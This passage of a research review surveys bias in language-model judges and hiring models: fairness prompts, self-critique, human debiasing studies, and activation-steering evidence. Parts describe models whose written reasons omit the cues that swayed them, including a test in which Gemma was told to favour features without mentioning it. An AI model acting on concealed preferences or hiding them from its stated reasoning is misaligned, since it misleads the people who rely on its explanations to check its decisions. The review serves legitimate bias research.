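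In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of a fair-minded judge instead of instructing them to be fair. The models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in several versions with different signs of gender and ethnicity. The prompt described either an ordinary recruiter with no training in avoiding bias, who often relied on intuition under time pressure, or a senior expert who used standardised methods and had received ethics or fairness training. In both roles, all five models gave the male versions higher average salaries, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Switching to the expert widened the gap in some models and narrowed it in others.

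The male versions also contained more stereotypically masculine descriptions, such as "decisive", so Keita and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to separate the wording from the name. A male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models when the model played the ordinary recruiter, and in one of four when it played the expert. The masculine wording raised it in every case. The expert role may have weakened the reaction to names but not to descriptions, though detecting a statistical effect in one role and not the other doesn't show that the effect differs between them. The roles also differed in experience and method, so one can't attribute any change to the fairness training.

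Newer models have large gaps too. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on questions about pay and prices in India's technology sector. Changing one stated fact about a person, such as caste, religion or disability, changed the suggested figure by 20.2% on average. Some of these questions have no obvious fair answer, so a general instruction to be fair may give a model too little guidance. If employers discriminate, an honest forecast of a graduate's salary will differ by caste, but perhaps the advice on what salary to ask for should be the same.

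Telling a judge to ignore a cue such as position can also make the bias worse. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey reports tests he ran at the Collective Intelligence Project. When judges compared two responses, they picked the second about 61% of the time across eight models. Telling them to "avoid any position biases" increased their preference for the second option by more than 5 points when the options were labeled (A) and (B). With other labels, the same instruction had different effects. Padolsey gives no figures for individual models, so it is hard to tell whether most judges reacted this way or a few reacted strongly.

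If a model judge has learned that "position bias" usually means favouring the first option, warning it about position bias might push it towards the second, even if it already favoured the second. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by telling the judge which option it tends to favour.

### Naming the bias and checking the verdict

The strongest evidence that instructions can work comes from Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B on seven cues, with 500 examples of each. In three new sets of examples, they used another model to make wrong answers more attractive and correct answers less so. For example, one question was what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong answer cites an invented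 2021 paper in which researchers documented that phones die.

The ordinary prompt already told the judge to "avoid any potential bias" and be as objective as possible, so the experiment compares a general fairness instruction with two kinds of more specific help. The first was a bias-aware prompt. The version for fabricated authority explained that judges tend to favour answers with academic sources whether or not the claims are true, and told the judge not to penalise an answer for lacking citations or sounding unsure. The second was self-critique, in which the judge looked at its first verdict, reasoned about whether the named bias had influenced it, and then decided again.

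The table below shows how often Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly, except for position, where it shows how often the verdict stayed the same when the answers swapped places. The last column comes from a further test in which the critic looked for "any systematic bias" without knowing which one to expect.

| Cue | General instruction | Warning that names the bias | Self-critique that names the bias | Generic self-critique |
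|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authority | 0.788 | 0.906 | 0.844 | 0.808 |
| Length | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.986 | 0.948 |
| Position | 0.874 | 0.856 | 0.918 | 0.932 |
| Majority opinion | 0.954 | 0.968 | 0.974 | 0.954 |
| Positive tone | 0.864 | 0.908 | 0.898 | 0.902 |
| Confident tone | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Polished formatting | 0.976 | 0.968 | 0.984 | 0.974 |

Across the three judges, self-critique beat the general instruction in 20 of 21 combinations of model and cue, by 4.6 points on average. The exception was gpt-oss-120b on position, where consistency fell from 0.800 to 0.782. Many of the individual gains are small, and one point is only five answers out of 500, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce 20 improvements out of 21.

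The warning was less dependable. It did worse than the general instruction in seven of the 21 combinations, mostly by less than a point, and on formatting it did slightly worse with all three judges. It helped most with fabricated authority, where Gemma's score rose from 0.510, barely above chance, to 0.748.

On that cue, the warning also beat self-critique with every judge. Of the 106 questions Claude first got wrong, the warning fixed 62 and self-critique fixed 28. In one failure of self-critique, the question was what link Wakefield's Lancet paper on autism confirmed. The judge chose an answer stating that Wakefield documented a link between the vaccine and autism over one stating, hesitantly, that there is no link. In its critique, the judge correctly wrote that the paper was fraudulent, yet it concluded that its choice was unbiased because the chosen answer responded more directly to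 the question. The critique prompt may have contributed, since its instructions were to report bias only on clear, specific evidence and to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased.

To check whether the judge was more lenient towards its own verdicts, Yin and colleagues also told Claude either that the verdict under review was its own or that it came from another model. This changed the results by at most 0.8 points. In the generic test, where the judge wasn't told which bias to look for, its critique worked as well as the specific one or better for position and positive tone. But for fabricated authority it gained only 2.0 points, compared with 5.6 for the specific critique, and for length only 0.8 compared with 4.6. Yin and colleagues conclude from this test that a judge can criticise itself almost as well without knowing which bias to look for, but a judge whose weaknesses nobody has identified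 would probably get less help than the headline result suggests.

They also tried an outside critic, RBD-8B, which other researchers had trained to detect four of the biases. On the three cues outside its training, it made the judges worse in five of nine cases. It also did badly on position, which was part of its training. Gemma's consistency fell from 0.837 to 0.604 with this critic, but rose to 0.878 with Gemma's own critique. The trained critic did help on length, where it was the best method for gpt-oss-120b.

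The new examples always put the attractive cue on the wrong answer, which makes these gains harder to interpret. A judge that started to distrust all citations would score higher, even if it now marked down correct answers with genuine references. Ruling this out would require putting citations on the correct answers as well and checking whether accuracy held up. The scores also combine the cue's effect with ordinary mistakes, because the judges never saw the same questions without the cue. Part of self-critique's advantage may come from the second attempt, since no condition had the judge try again without any mention of bias.

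Changing how a model judge is run can affect its accuracy and its bias differently. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of running a judge, including scoring rubrics, step-by-step reasoning and majority votes, but none was an instruction to be fair. It measured accuracy by how often the judges agreed with people's preferences. To measure bias, it gave the judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings and bullet points, and took the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one.

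Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 65.2% and lowered its formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49. Combining reasoning, a rubric and judging in both orders raised agreement further, to 69.5%, but raised formatting bias to 0.73, so choosing between the two methods by agreement alone would have selected the one with more formatting bias.

### Why the results disagree

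Vague wording explains only some of the failures. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, replacing the general instruction with a specific warning raised the three judges' accuracy by an average of 15.7 points on fabricated authority, but by only 1.3 points on the other six cues. In hiring, Karvonen and Marks's models made an error even after being given a description of it.

The kind of cue may matter more. A judge that already knows phones survive overcharging only has to ignore an impressive citation, and a warning can prompt it to do that. Length is harder to correct for because those examples were maths problems, and knowing that long solutions can be wrong doesn't reveal the mistake in one. With Gemma, the warning about length reduced accuracy from 0.764 to 0.754, while self-critique raised it to 0.916, perhaps because it gave the judge another chance to check the calculations.

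The position warning instructed the judge to reconsider whether the second answer might be better if it was leaning towards the first by default. This resembles the consider-the-opposite instruction that worked for people in the 1984 experiments. Consistency improved for two judges and fell for Claude. This is a weak test of considering the opposite, because a warning about favouring only the first answer could itself make a judge prefer the second.

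Yin and colleagues tested most of their cues on tasks with a correct answer, which hiring decisions usually lack. When a judge tries to disregard a name, there is no fact that settles whether a borderline candidate deserves an interview, so it can't check whether it has corrected too little or too much. This may be the main reason why instructions look so much more effective in one set of experiments than in the other. But the experiments also differ in their models, cues and measures, and nobody has yet varied only the presence of a correct answer. Yin and colleagues say that their findings may not carry over to subjective tasks such as judging creative writing.

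Model strength explains only the most extreme results. None of the larger models responded to a fairness instruction by accepting or rejecting everyone, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, both capable models, still showed gaps of several points under most of the instructions. In the experiment with factual questions, the weakest judge, Gemma, gained the most from both the warning and self-critique, partly because it had the most room to improve.

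Realistic context can also matter because a model may recognise an artificial test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) asked models whether the material in front of them was a fairness test. Claude Sonnet 5 said yes for 100% of the cases in an openly comparative format, 48% in a disguised format and 10% when it saw a single case. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, instructions would look more effective in simple experiments than in real use. A paragraph about discrimination might itself reveal the test. So far this is only a possibility, as no model in the study showed a gap between Black and White candidates that remained significant after statistical correction, even when the format disguised the comparison.

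## Can a judge correct a bias it does not notice?

Warnings about bias have had equally mixed effects on people. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed experiments that alerted people to something that might distort their judgment. They report that the warning removed the distortion in some studies, but that in others people adjusted too little, too much or not at all (passage reprinted by the economics site Econlib, 2010).

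Their explanation is that a person must meet several conditions at once to correct a biased judgment. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (2002), a later chapter that updates the argument, gives the example of Ms. Green, a partner in a law firm. She interviews Mr. Jones, a young African-American lawyer, finds him arrogant and not brilliant enough, and argues against hiring him. She later wonders whether his race affected her impression. To correct for it, she would have to be aware that race had influenced her, want to remove that influence, know its direction and size, and have enough control over her judgment to adjust it by the right amount. She may well want to correct it, but if race did influence her, she experienced it as Mr. Jones seeming arrogant, and she can't tell how much of that impression came from his race.

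A fairness instruction mainly motivates a judge to correct its bias. "Do not discriminate" doesn't specify what needs correcting or by how much. Some instructions list race, gender and age, but the judge can't tell from the list whether any of these traits is affecting its judgments.

Direction and size matter because a correction only works if it matches the bias:

remaining cue effect = original cue effect + correction

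Suppose a "GPT-2" label lowers an answer's score by 0.8 points. A judge that adds 0.3 points to compensate under-corrects, leaving a penalty of 0.5. If it adds 1.5 points, it over-corrects, and the label raises the score by 0.7. If it corrects as if the label had raised the score, and subtracts 0.5 points, the penalty grows to 1.3. A judge that over-corrects on some answers and under-corrects on others could have an average cue effect of zero while getting most individual scores wrong.

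People often over-correct for bias. If something has just made them think about kindness, they usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. Wilson and Brekke report that when people realise the thought had an arbitrary source, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would. *Reactance to Transgressors*, a study of how evaluators punish misconduct, attributes this over-correction to the difficulty of estimating how large a bias is.

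### Correcting by theory

In Wegener and Petty's flexible correction model, from the 1990s, people adjust their judgments according to their own theories of what biases them. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) describes how someone looks for possible biases, finds one, forms a theory of its direction and size, and then adjusts if motivated and able to. If the theory is wrong, the adjustment can make a biased judgment worse or distort a fair one.

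In this model, wanting to be accurate isn't enough to correct a bias. Petty and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw an advertisement while in a pleasant or neutral mood. When the product was more relevant to them, they thought harder about it, but their mood influenced them just as much. The bias then worked through their reasoning, because a good mood gave them more favourable thoughts about the product.

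Their own experiments had Ohio State students read a speech in favour of a proposed final exam and then give their opinion of the exam. The speaker had either praised the students or compared them unfavourably with those at the University of Michigan, a rival. In the first experiment, with 120 students, those given no further instruction favoured the exam more when the speaker was likable (0.18 against −0.35 on a standardised scale). Among those told not to let their opinion of the speaker influence them, the difference slightly reversed (−0.07 against 0.23). Strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by a similar margin with or without the instruction, so it didn't seem to make students weigh the arguments more carefully, although they received it only after reading the speech.

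The second experiment tested what happens when there is little bias to correct. Some students were told that the exam might start the following year, which gave them a reason to concentrate on the arguments. Among those who got no correction instruction, the speaker's likability made little difference (9.00 against 8.43 on a scale from −16 to 16). Those who got the instruction adjusted anyway, and the disliked speaker persuaded them more than the likable one. With seven students in each condition, this is weak evidence by itself, but Petty and colleagues cite other experiments in which people corrected for the bias they expected instead of the one they had.

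People can also lack the motivation to correct a bias. Partway through the second experiment, Ohio State's previously undefeated football team lost to Michigan. Students tested after the loss reported making less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker, and the instruction had no effect on them. The researchers suggest that people may not correct for a dislike they think is justified. Schmader and colleagues add that people who feel this way may even strengthen their negative response.

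In *The Impact of Awareness on Reducing Social Bias in Behavior*, Axt (2017) found that four prominent interventions all reduced favouritism towards physically attractive applicants in an admissions task. Each intervention made people aware that applicants differed in attractiveness and asked them to be fair. When Axt tested awareness and motivation separately, only awareness reduced the bias. That awareness had no effect on bias involving a second irrelevant trait.

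*Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias* (2018) reports seven further studies, with more than 7,000 participants, that support the same conclusion. Asking people to avoid one named bias reduced that bias slightly (r = 0.095, or about 0.19 standard deviations if the groups were of equal size), but had almost no effect on a bias that nobody had mentioned (r = 0.006). Warning people about many biases at once, or about bias in general, did not consistently help.

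### Do a judge's reasons mention the cue?

The closest observable proxy for a model's awareness of a cue is whether its written reasons mention it. Karvonen and Marks examined the reasons that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o gave in hiring tests where their decisions showed significant gaps. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any justification that mentioned race or gender.

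In one test, Claude Sonnet 4, which had been trained to reason before answering, selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and it never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning on them. If it had mentioned them 5% of the time, the chance of finding no mention in 63 independent cases would be about 4%. Some of the flips may have been random changes on borderline candidates, with no demographic influence to mention, but randomness can't explain a gap of 10 points.

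Arcuschin and colleagues searched for unmentioned cues without deciding in advance what they were. For each task, a language model read 30 sample inputs and proposed features that might affect decisions. The researchers then added or removed each feature and compared seven models' decisions on résumés, loan applications and university applications. The biases that models rarely cited shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6 points.

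Claude Sonnet 4 judged two loan applications that differed only in one sentence about religious affiliation. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation reads like an ordinary financial argument. The religious cue seems to have changed how the model weighed relevant facts, as good mood did for the people who had more favourable thoughts, so rereading either explanation would probably not reveal the prejudice.

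Training a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily make its explanations more complete. On the loan task, Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unmentioned biases in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as in a related model without that training.

Other models do mention such cues. Grok 4.1 Fast cited one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions it sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour ("adds diversity value"), while in lending it called such facts irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues note that the biases in its admissions decisions persist even though it mentions them. In Wilson and Brekke's terms, Grok met the condition of awareness in these cases but did not try to correct the bias.

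A judge's failure to mention a cue is also weak evidence that it did not notice the cue. To test their method for detecting hidden biases, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain features and not to mention this in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of 40 such biases. Gemma could therefore act on a preference stated in its prompt without mentioning it.

In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked whether models' reasoning was biased as well as their answers. They gave five open models questions from a benchmark covering 11 kinds of social bias. A typical question asks which of two people committed a crime when the text doesn't contain the answer. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases. Even at 0.6, bias in the reasoning would account for only 36%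 of the variation in the answers' bias.

The paper contrasts this with people, whose biased decisions it assumes come with biased thoughts. Ms. Green is a counterexample, since her only conscious thought was that Mr. Jones seemed arrogant. Still, when Rajwal and colleagues inserted unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models gave less biased answers, and biased reasoning had the opposite effect. A judge might therefore do better if it wrote down the cue and why it is irrelevant. But the models were answering trivia-like questions about strangers, not evaluating anything, and another language model decided which thoughts counted as biased.

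### Direction and size

Models may also misjudge the direction of their own bias. In the tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, every gender bias that the models did not mention favoured women, and every unmentioned racial or ethnic bias favoured minority applicants. Many of these results come from different tests of the same bias, so they are not independent. Much of the writing about hiring discrimination describes the opposite pattern. If a model learned from such text which groups are disadvantaged, and corrected for that when told to be fair, it would increase its existing bias.

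This could help explain the gaps in favour of Black candidates in Karvonen and Marks's experiments, which included no prompts without a fairness instruction for comparison. One could test this by asking the judge which group it tends to favour, then comparing its decisions with and without the instruction to see whether they shift in the direction its answer predicts.

The size of a bias is even harder for a judge to estimate. None of these studies asked a judge how many points a cue adds to its scores. Even an accurate estimate might not stay useful, because the size of a bias depends on the rest of the prompt. For example, Mistral's racial gap grew severalfold when Karvonen and Marks added details about the employer.

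### What naming the bias supplies

A judge may not need to notice its bias if whoever wrote the prompt has already noticed it. The experiments on people support this idea, since naming a bias made the difference there. So do the gains Yin and colleagues got from warning judges about fabricated citations. The table shows how far each kind of prompt meets Wilson and Brekke's conditions.

| Condition | Fairness instruction | Bias-aware prompt |
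|---|---|---|
| Awareness | At most a list of traits | Yes, for the named bias |
| Motivation | Yes | Yes |
| Direction | No | Yes, if the author has it right for this judge |
| Size | No | Rarely |
| Control | No | No |

A prompt could state the size of the bias, for example by telling the judge that it scores answers with a certain label 0.8 points too low. But someone would have to measure that number with the same prompt and similar answers, and anyone who had it could add 0.8 points to the score afterwards instead. Hiring decisions are harder to correct because the output is a yes or no, and a gap of 5 percentage points between groups doesn't show which candidates should get a different answer.

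A correction can also go in the wrong direction. People who write warnings about bias usually base them on published work on other models, and a judge may not share those models' bias. It could then make the same mistake as the students who corrected for a dislike that had hardly affected them, and the warning might create a bias in a judge that had none.

The biggest gap is cues that nobody anticipated. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who knew Spanish by 4 points, although the job description didn't mention languages. Unlike the other six models, it didn't cite Spanish in its reasoning. Two Gemma models had approval rates 3.3 and 4.4 points higher for loan applications written in a formal tone. Few people writing a prompt for a lender would think to warn about tone, and even the automated search finds only the features that a language model proposes.

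Racial bias can also come from cues less obvious than names. Karvonen and Marks took the names off résumés and added one line about membership in a college's alumni network. Despite anti-bias instructions, open models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges also differ in prestige, so race may not fully explain the preference, although edits to the models' activations suggest that it plays a part. A warning about names would not cover this cue, and a warning about race might cover it only if the model connected the college with race when applying the warning.

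Wilson and Brekke's conditions describe human minds, so they serve here only as a checklist of what a prompt might leave out, not as a theory of how language models work. "Motivation" in a model means only that its output tends to follow the request. A model could also stop responding to a cue without noticing it, for instance because further training changed its weights. Even in people, Petty and colleagues expect well-practised corrections to become less conscious. A model's stated reasons can omit something that plainly affected its decision, so finding out whether it registered the cue requires looking at its activations.

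## What happens inside a judge when a cue sways its verdict?

A cue can leave a trace in a judge's activations without affecting the verdict. A model computes different numbers for "Emily" and "Lakisha" because the words differ, just as it does for "sofa" and "couch". To test whether a difference matters, researchers change the activations directly and see whether the verdict changes.

### From correlation to cause

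A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. Researchers often record the list for the last token before the verdict, because by then the model can draw on the whole text. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers.

Researchers run the model on both versions of many counterfactual pairs and subtract the activations for the unsigned answer from those for the labelled one. For example, if an unsigned answer gives (2, 5, 1) at some layer and the same answer labelled "GPT-2" gives (2, 4, 3), the difference is (0, −1, 2). Averaging these differences over hundreds of answers keeps what the label changes consistently and cancels out effects specific to individual answers. The average estimates the label's direction.

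The next step is steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list, v is the direction and α sets the size of the push. A positive α pushes the activations of an unlabelled answer towards those of a labelled one, and a negative α does the reverse. If the push lowers the score of an unlabelled answer, the direction can cause lower scores.

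But any large disturbance might lower scores, so researchers repeat the test with a random direction of the same length. The result is informative only if the label's direction changes scores much more than the random one does.

Nguyen and Tan used a different test, copying part of the model's activations from one applicant to another. They searched for a part that carries race, so that copying it would have the same effect on the decision as changing the applicant's name. In Gemma 2B, copying this part produced the same decision as changing the name in up to 85% of admissions tests, where guessing would give about 50%. Because the copied values come from a real application, this test doesn't push the model to extremes. But the copied part covers 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in Gemma's activations, so it may carry more than race.

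### Seven cues in seven judges

*Inside the Unfair Judge* is the most detailed study of judges. Xu and colleagues added seven kinds of cue to answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. Each cue had a flattering and an unflattering version. Seven judges then scored the answers from 1 to 10.

The table shows how each cue changed the average score that Llama-3.1-8B gave, which was 5.84 without cues.

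| Cue | Flattering / unflattering version | Flattering | Unflattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | Most reviewers liked it / few did | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author's group | Advocate / known extremist | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Citations | Added reference / "citation needed" | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Length | Slightly longer / shorter | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Revision | Carefully revised / raw AI output | +0.77 | −0.57 |
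| Source | GPT-4 / GPT-2 | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Tone | Scholarly / emotional | +0.17 | −0.07 |

For all seven judges, unflattering cues lowered scores more than flattering cues raised them. Praise from other reviewers even lowered scores. The average penalty for unflattering cues ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. The average gain from flattering cues was at most 0.24 points, even after excluding the two kinds that lowered scores.

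A note saying "claims above are not supported by any cited source" may be a fair reason to mark an answer down. To check, Xu and colleagues asked people to compare answers with and without four of the cues, and their ratings of quality hardly differed. This only partly rules out the possibility, because the raters saw both versions and could tell that the text was the same, whereas the judge saw one version at a time.

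Another possible explanation is that the judges had no room to reward anything, because their scores were already near the top of the scale. To test this, the researchers varied the prompt. With a version that began "You are a fair judge", GPT-4.1 gave answers without cues an average score of about 8.5. A strict version, which reserved scores of 7 and above for exceptional answers, brought the average down to 5.3. The imbalance persisted under both prompts, and also when the judge had to write out its reasoning before scoring.

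| Prompt for GPT-4.1 | Flattering cues | Unflattering cues |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | −0.01 | −0.75 |
| Fair, with written reasoning | −0.06 | −0.86 |
| Strict | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| Strict, with written reasoning | +0.03 | −0.35 |

Telling GPT-4.1 that it was a fair judge did not prevent a penalty of about three quarters of a point. The experiment can't show whether the word "fair" helped, since every prompt mentioned fairness or strictness. The penalty may be smaller under the strict prompt just because scores were lower and had less room to fall.

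### Steering the scores

Xu and colleagues then examined activations in three open judges, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. Answers without cues formed a tight cluster, and most answers with cues lay well outside it.

The researchers estimated each cue's direction using only the answers whose scores had moved by at least two points. For a given cue, the main direction accounted for 39% to 47% of the variation in how activations shifted from answer to answer, and the top five together accounted for 83% to 89%. The researchers therefore describe each bias as occupying three to five directions, and they steered along one of them. The directions for the same cue partly lined up across the three judges, with cosine similarities between 0.47 and 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

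Steering Llama-3.1-8B along a cue's direction lowered the scores of answers that contained no cue. The table compares this change, in points, with the effects of writing the cue into the answer, steering along a different cue's direction, and steering along a random direction.

| Unflattering cue | Written cue | Its own direction | Another cue's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
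| Majority opinion | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's group | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

According to the paper's summary, random directions had a tenth of the effect of the real ones. The detailed results are a little weaker, with the real directions having about 6 to 11 times the effect of random ones, but they still rule out the idea that any push of that size would have the same effect. The fourth column shows that the directions are partly shared. Steering along the wrong cue's direction had less than half the effect of the right one, but about three to four times the effect of a random one. Some of what the researchers found may therefore be a general tendency to score lower, which would make sense because they chose answers whose scores had dropped.

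Steering also worked in reverse, though only partially. Subtracting the direction from answers with an unflattering cue closed 52% to 62% of the gap between their scores and the original scores for the three cues tested. On answers not used to estimate the direction, it closed 45% to 54%.

These experiments show that steering along the direction is enough to move scores. They don't show that a written cue normally moves scores by the same route, a limitation Xu and colleagues state explicitly. Steering also moved scores about twice as far as the written cue did, which is another reason for caution. To identify the cue's normal route, researchers would need to follow its influence through the model step by step, which the study did not do.

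### Predicting which scores will drop

If the bias directions matter in ordinary judging, they should help predict which answers the judge will mark down. Xu and colleagues trained a simple predictor on six of the benchmarks, using only how far each answer's activations lay along those directions, and tested it on the other three.

They report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the predictor gives a higher risk to an answer that lost at least a point because of a cue than to one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The activation-based predictor scored 0.82, while GPT-4o-mini, which read the answers and estimated the risk from the text, scored about 0.63. The comparison somewhat favours the activation-based predictor, because it had learned from examples of this judge's mistakes and GPT-4o-mini had not.

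It was easier to tell from the activations whether an answer contained an unflattering cue at all, with an AUC of 0.97. The judge's activations thus reflected the cue almost every time, including many times when the score didn't drop.

### Equal decisions, different activations

A judge can also register a cue without showing bias in its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied this at the Bank of England in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, using invented mortgage applications. They wrote 1,500 pairs that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans, and had Google's Gemma-3-12B approve or deny each application. It approved 27.27% of the applicants with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, and these split 12 to 10.

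The average difference between the model's activations on the two versions grew across layers, from a length of nearly 0 to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. The paper calls this amplification, but the activations as a whole also get larger in later layers. The difference was about 1% of their size both at layer 24, where it starts to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks.

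Tripathy and Buckmann then added the difference back into the model as a steering direction. They pushed the activations for 32 approved applications with White names towards those for applications with Black names. In layers 18 to 24, the strongest push turned almost every approval into a denial. Pushing approved applications with Black names the other way changed few decisions, and neither push turned many denials into approvals.

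Pushes in later layers had little effect, even though the difference was largest there. The researchers then took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, where it reversed all 32 approvals at a quarter of the maximum strength. The late difference can therefore affect decisions when it is added at an earlier layer. But it is much larger than the difference from layer 24, so the same multiplier gives a bigger push, and its greater effect doesn't show that it carries a clearer racial signal.

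The strongest push was 40 times the average difference between a Black and a White name, far beyond anything a real application would produce, so it may have simply disrupted the model. As a control, the researchers used differences between two names from the same racial group, which had much less effect. But those differences were also much shorter, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling them to equal length, so this control is weaker than the random directions that Xu and colleagues used. The best evidence against simple disruption is that an equally strong push in the opposite direction had little effect.

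The asymmetry did not hold across models. Qwen2.5-14B also made equal decisions, but steering had the most effect on applicants with Black names, and in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced no reliable reversals. The model stopped putting most of its probability on the two permitted answers, which suggests that steering had broken its output. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in the same model by limiting the steering so that at least 93% of outputs were still valid scores. So a hidden difference in one model is a poor guide to which group, if any, it could harm in another.

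### A risk or harmless knowledge?

Tripathy and Buckmann regard the hidden difference as a suppressed bias that could return. Hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks make this plausible, since racial gaps grew when the prompt described the employer. Tripathy and Buckmann also showed that people can deliberately induce racial bias in the model through its prompt or a little further training.

The hidden difference can also involve perceived expertise, which is closer to merit than race is. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, estimated a direction for expertise in the model's activations by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with ones written by a beginner. Adding this direction raised the share of applicants that Gemma-2-2B would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8%. Changing only an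 applicant's apparent race or gender shifted the activations along the direction but produced no significant gaps in hiring rates. A model has to recognize that a name is typically Black to understand a text, but it doesn't have to connect the name with expertise. However, the direction is an imperfect measure of perceived competence, since rejected candidates in Llama-3-8B often scored higher on it than accepted ones.

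Training a model to behave well may leave such associations in place. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examined models that process both pictures and text. When a picture left a worker's gender unclear, the models' activations associated florists and nurses with women, yet some or most of the models answered "male" when forced to choose. The pattern existed before the models were trained to be helpful and safe, and that training strengthened it.

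The other reading is that the model knows what a name implies and rightly ignores it. We don't call a recruiter biased for noticing that an applicant is a woman if she gets the same decision a man would. The knowledge can also be useful, since a model that couldn't connect names with race couldn't help check a bank's past decisions for discrimination. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) argues that suppressing sensitive concepts can make a model worse at detecting bias, which would also make it harder for a judge to correct its own. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether removing the information would be desirable.

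The size of a difference in a model's activations is a poor guide to how much its behaviour differs. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, had six open models recommend books, films and games to users described as, for example, a man or a woman. Across users, the correlation between the change in activations and the change in recommendations averaged only 0.04 to 0.22, depending on the type of product and the trait.

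Which reading fits depends on whether any realistic input would make the difference in the model's activations affect its decision. Steering can't answer that, because it multiplies the effect of an applicant's name by 40, which no real mortgage application could do. If a lender always uses the same prompt, equal decisions on many matched applications are strong evidence of fair treatment, whatever the activations contain. But a difference in activations is a good reason to test more prompts when the model is a general-purpose judge whose prompts change from week to week.

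### Inside a judge that has been told to be fair

A judge's activations can help show whether a fairness instruction removed a bias or only suppressed it. Suppose a "GPT-2" label moves the activations 2 units along the bias direction and lowers the score by 0.8 points, and adding the instruction stops the score from dropping. If the activations still move 2 units, the judge still represents the label but no longer uses it in scoring, which points to suppression. If they don't move, the instruction has blocked the label's effect on that direction, but this doesn't prove removal because the judge might still represent the label along another direction.

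No published study appears to have made this comparison in a judge. The closest result is in a 2025 workshop paper by Cassese, Puccetti and Esuli. Prompts that asked for fairness reduced stereotyped outputs, but biased continuations remained more probable across the model's layers. That looks like suppression, although the result concerns how a model continues a text, not how it scores one.

Lu and colleagues also report that better prompts made recommendations about 5% less sensitive to the user's identity without changing the internal difference. This is weak evidence, because they assumed this pattern for half of the cases instead of measuring it, and they did not design the prompts as fairness instructions.

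Prompts can change a model's internal processing in other ways. *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (2025) found that some attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text, contributed more to biased answers when the model answered directly than when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A fairness instruction might likewise change which parts of a judge affect its verdict.

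A fairness instruction might also change the direction that carries the cue in the model's activations. When Nguyen and Tan rewrote their applications as bulleted lists, the part of the activations that had carried race no longer worked as before. Anyone comparing a judge with and without a fairness instruction would therefore need to estimate the direction separately under each prompt. Otherwise, a bias that had moved to another direction could seem to have disappeared.

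## Does training a judge against bias remove it?

Training can make a judge much less sensitive to the cues in its training examples. Researchers have rarely checked whether the improvement extends to other cues. In some cases, the judge may have learned to penalize a cue instead of ignoring it.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so unlike an instruction, it affects verdicts even when the prompt doesn't mention fairness. But a model learns only what helps it do well on its training examples. If every wrong answer in those examples has a citation, the model can't learn from them whether to ignore citations or count them against an answer.

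### What one training pair rewards

Suppose a judge has to choose between a correct answer and a wrong one. It picks the correct answer 90% of the time when neither has a label, and 60% of the time when the correct one carries the label "GPT-2". Its developers train it on both versions and give it a reward of 1 for each correct choice. The expected reward for the pair is

0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5

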